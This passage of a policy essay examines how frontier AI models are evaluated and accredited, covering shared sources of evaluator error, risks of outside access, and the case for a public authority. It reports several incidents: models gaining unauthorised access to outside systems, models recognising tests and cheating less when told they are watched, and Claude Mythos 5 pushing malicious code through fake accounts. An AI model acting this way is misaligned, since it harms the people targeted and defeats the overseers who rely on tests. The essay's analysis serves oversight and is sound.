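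Evaluators also face similar limits on access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes developers that restrict access over security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need. If no evaluator can examine a model's internal workings, they may all miss a danger that is visible only there.

Evaluators have a small supply of people and money to draw on. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a report on a February 2026 workshop, says that demand from industry is still weak and venture capitalists are hesitant to invest. Evaluators that recruit from the same few laboratories will tend to share ideas about which dangers are plausible. If two of them also depend on the same donor, they may both avoid findings that would embarrass the donor. Brundage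 and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would reduce conflicts of interest but further shrink the pool of available staff.

One evaluator may serve several developers, or one supplier may build the tests that several teams run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during evaluations built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) names the partner as Irregular and attributes the first three cases to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

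The misconfiguration led to intrusions rather than false verdicts, so it is only an analogy for a shared error of judgement. But it shows how one supplier's mistake can recur in tests of different models over several months. The case also gives some support for using a second reviewer. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and it found them while assembling material for METR.

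### Models that recognise tests

The shared cause that is hardest to remove is in the model itself. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, every evaluator may see the same unrepresentative behaviour, even if they have different staff, funders and software.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's tests of models before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one of these tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same behaviour in two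 Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness does affect a model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the essay also criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, a relying party cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

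A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher did the work in a couple of days, on one artificial environment, and calls it very tentative.

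An OpenAI study by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, yet telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

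The two findings may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour showed that it was being tested and also gave a hint of what the test measured. If so, models respond less to knowing they are being tested than to their guess about the test's purpose. Recognising a test could then cause false failures as well as false passes. Evaluators whose tests suggest different purposes might also get different errors, which is a reason to vary the tests deliberately.

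### Which shared causes can an accreditor reduce?

| Shared cause | What would weaken it | Likely progress |
|---|---|---|
| Common benchmarks and tools | Private test sets; a second scoring program | Large and quick, though scores become harder to compare |
| The same limits on access | A legal right to see models and records | Large, if the law compels developers |
| Few staff and funders | Training, and payment from a common levy | Slow |
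| Shared evaluators and suppliers | Disclosure of suppliers; limits on market share | Moderate, but limits are costly while there are few evaluators |
| Models that recognise tests | Comparison with real use; varied and more realistic tests; tools that read internal states | Small at present |

Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is probably the most promising response to models recognizing tests. It requires records of what the model did outside tests, so it works best for models that a company already uses internally or has released to a few customers. It is of little use for assessing rare catastrophes, which don't appear in records of ordinary use.

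Having evaluators use different methods is a cheaper remedy than requiring more signatures. Speakers at Fathom's workshop noted that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while some failures emerge only after hundreds of exchanges. An accreditor could therefore pair an evaluator that makes many short attacks with one that runs long, realistic projects. Agreement between these two would tell the accreditor more than agreement between two teams running the same benchmark.

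Random assignment conflicts slightly with the use of different methods, because a random draw could pick two evaluators with the same approach. The accreditor could group evaluators by method and draw one from each group. Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which firms are appointed from a pool of auditors according to their expertise. With only three or four evaluators, however, a group would often contain only one, and developers could predict the result of the draw.

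### Disagreement that relying parties can read

A two-of-three rule hides the third evaluator's verdict. If two evaluators pass Model M and the third finds a serious danger, an insurer should know this before it decides. Similarly, courts with several judges publish dissenting opinions because they show how close the case was and which argument might later prevail.

One incident shows what a published disagreement can add. In July, AISI found that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic analysed the incident separately and published their analyses on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions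 in 9 of 43 runs.

Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. If training is the reason, the improvement should carry over to ordinary use, but if awareness is the reason, it might disappear there. A joint statement that newer models behave better would have been true but would have left out this disagreement, which was the most useful part.

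A dissenting verdict is of little use if the developer can block it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and a developer with that power can make a split decision look unanimous. An accreditor should require a certificate to include every verdict and forbid the developer from blocking any of them. If the details would help attackers, the dissenter should at least be able to publish its conclusion and how confident it is, and send its reasons to the accreditor.

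### More evaluators mean more people with access

Every evaluator with deep access is another possible source of a leak. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside access:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers;
- tampering with the model;
- discovery of ways past its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen passwords or keys;
- access that continues after the work has ended.

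Google supported their work, and developers benefit from emphasis on these dangers. But the list is reasonable, and the paper aims to make access safer rather than prevent it.

A thief needs to succeed against only one evaluator, so the formula for certificate shopping also applies to theft. If each evaluator has a 2% chance per year of leaking a model's weights, the chance that at least one of three leaks them is 5.9%. For the most dangerous models, this added risk could cancel the benefit of a second opinion, since a stolen model can be used without any of its safeguards.

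The risk depends heavily on how each evaluator works. An evaluator that only sends questions to a model cannot copy its weights directly. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access a task requires, for a limited time. An evaluator that needs the weights could work on the developer's premises and take nothing away. The second evaluator could often work with less access than the first, but it would then be less able to contradict the first evaluator.

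### Several accreditors, at home and abroad

The accreditor is also a single point of trust, and a scheme could have several. If one were corrupt or slow, evaluators and relying parties could turn to another. But an evaluator that needs only one approval will apply to the most lenient accreditor. If three accreditors each wrongly admit a bad evaluator 5% of the time, independently, a bad evaluator that can apply to all three gets in about 14% of the time. Competition could make this worse, because an accreditor funded by fees loses income when it refuses applicants.

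Fathom expects competition to have the opposite effect, at least among evaluators, with licensed bodies competing in a "race to the top" in the quality of evaluations. That could happen if the customers wanted the most thorough evaluation available, as a hospital or an insurer that has to pay for accidents might. Under most present proposals, however, the customers are developers, and the evidence from Gujarat supports the pessimists.

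Requiring two accreditors to approve each evaluator would stop evaluators from seeking out the most lenient accreditor, but it would also double the paperwork in a field that already has too few evaluators. It is probably better to have one accreditor per country and have another body inspect its work and hear appeals.

If the United States accepted evaluators that Britain or Germany had accredited, the loss of one American evaluator would matter less. Governments have not done this. AISI's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart covers best practices in evaluation and the sharing of research, and a June statement with Germany is a promise to cooperate on managing risks. As AISI describes them, neither commits one country to accept another's verdicts. Sharing best practices may even make the institutes more alike, so that they overlook the same things.

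Full recognition would also bring back shopping for certificates on a larger scale, because developers could go to the country with the weakest accreditor. A country could avoid most of this with a narrower form of recognition, in which it accepts foreign evaluators as candidates for its own assignments but still decides which of them examines which model. It would gain the extra staff without accepting a foreign government's standards, though it might still hesitate to show foreigners a model with military uses.

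### The case for one strong public authority

Many of these difficulties disappear if a single public authority evaluates the most dangerous models itself. Developers cannot shop around for an evaluator when there is only one. The authority does not depend on their fees, and the law can give it access that no private contract would. Fewer people outside the developer need to handle the model. When something goes wrong, everyone knows who was responsible.

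Other industries offer some support. In the nine regimes that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies do more of the auditing where harm to outsiders could be severe, risks are uncertain, information is sensitive and checking is expensive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Frontier AI looks more like aviation on all four counts, but the study describes who does the auditing and does not measure how well it works.

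Six very large developers might need only a dozen reports a year, which weakens the usual argument that private auditors are needed to handle a large volume of work. The authority would also not be very expensive by the industry's standards. If it had 300 staff at $400,000 each, it would cost $120 million a year, or $360 million over three years. That is about 0.6% of the $60 billion that six developers together must have spent on AI, at a minimum, to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act.

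Shared flaws strengthen the case for a single evaluator. If certification requires approval from two of three evaluators with the shared flaw above, about 3.1% of unsafe models still pass. If putting the scarce experts into one body with full access reduced its error rate from 5% to 3%, that body would do about as well as all three, with fewer opportunities for leaks. Splitting the same experts among three organisations might make each one worse at evaluation.

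AISI assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues, which shows that a public evaluator can do this work. But relying on AISI alone is risky. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after an incident, while it tightened its controls. It reported the incident on 4 August and announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation. The pause was responsible, but if nobody else could have run such tests, developers would have had to wait or release models without that testing.

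A public authority is also exposed to political pressure. Hurel and colleagues note that the US government refocused its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on national security in 2025, and a later government could change the center's priorities again. The recent replacement of nearly the whole audit oversight board points to the same risk. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of a rival country's could press its own evaluator for a favourable verdict. Private evaluators depend on developers, so public and private evaluators are at least likely to be biased for different reasons.

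The case for one authority is therefore strongest for the legal powers to enter the company, choose who examines the model and decide whether it may be released, and weaker for assessing the model. A government can reasonably hold those powers, and for the gravest risks it should also do its own tests. But at least one outside evaluator, with different methods and a different source of income, should examine the same model and be free to publish its disagreement. The authority could still overrule the evaluator, and would remain a single point of trust for the decision, but it would have to do so in public, with the contrary evidence already on record.
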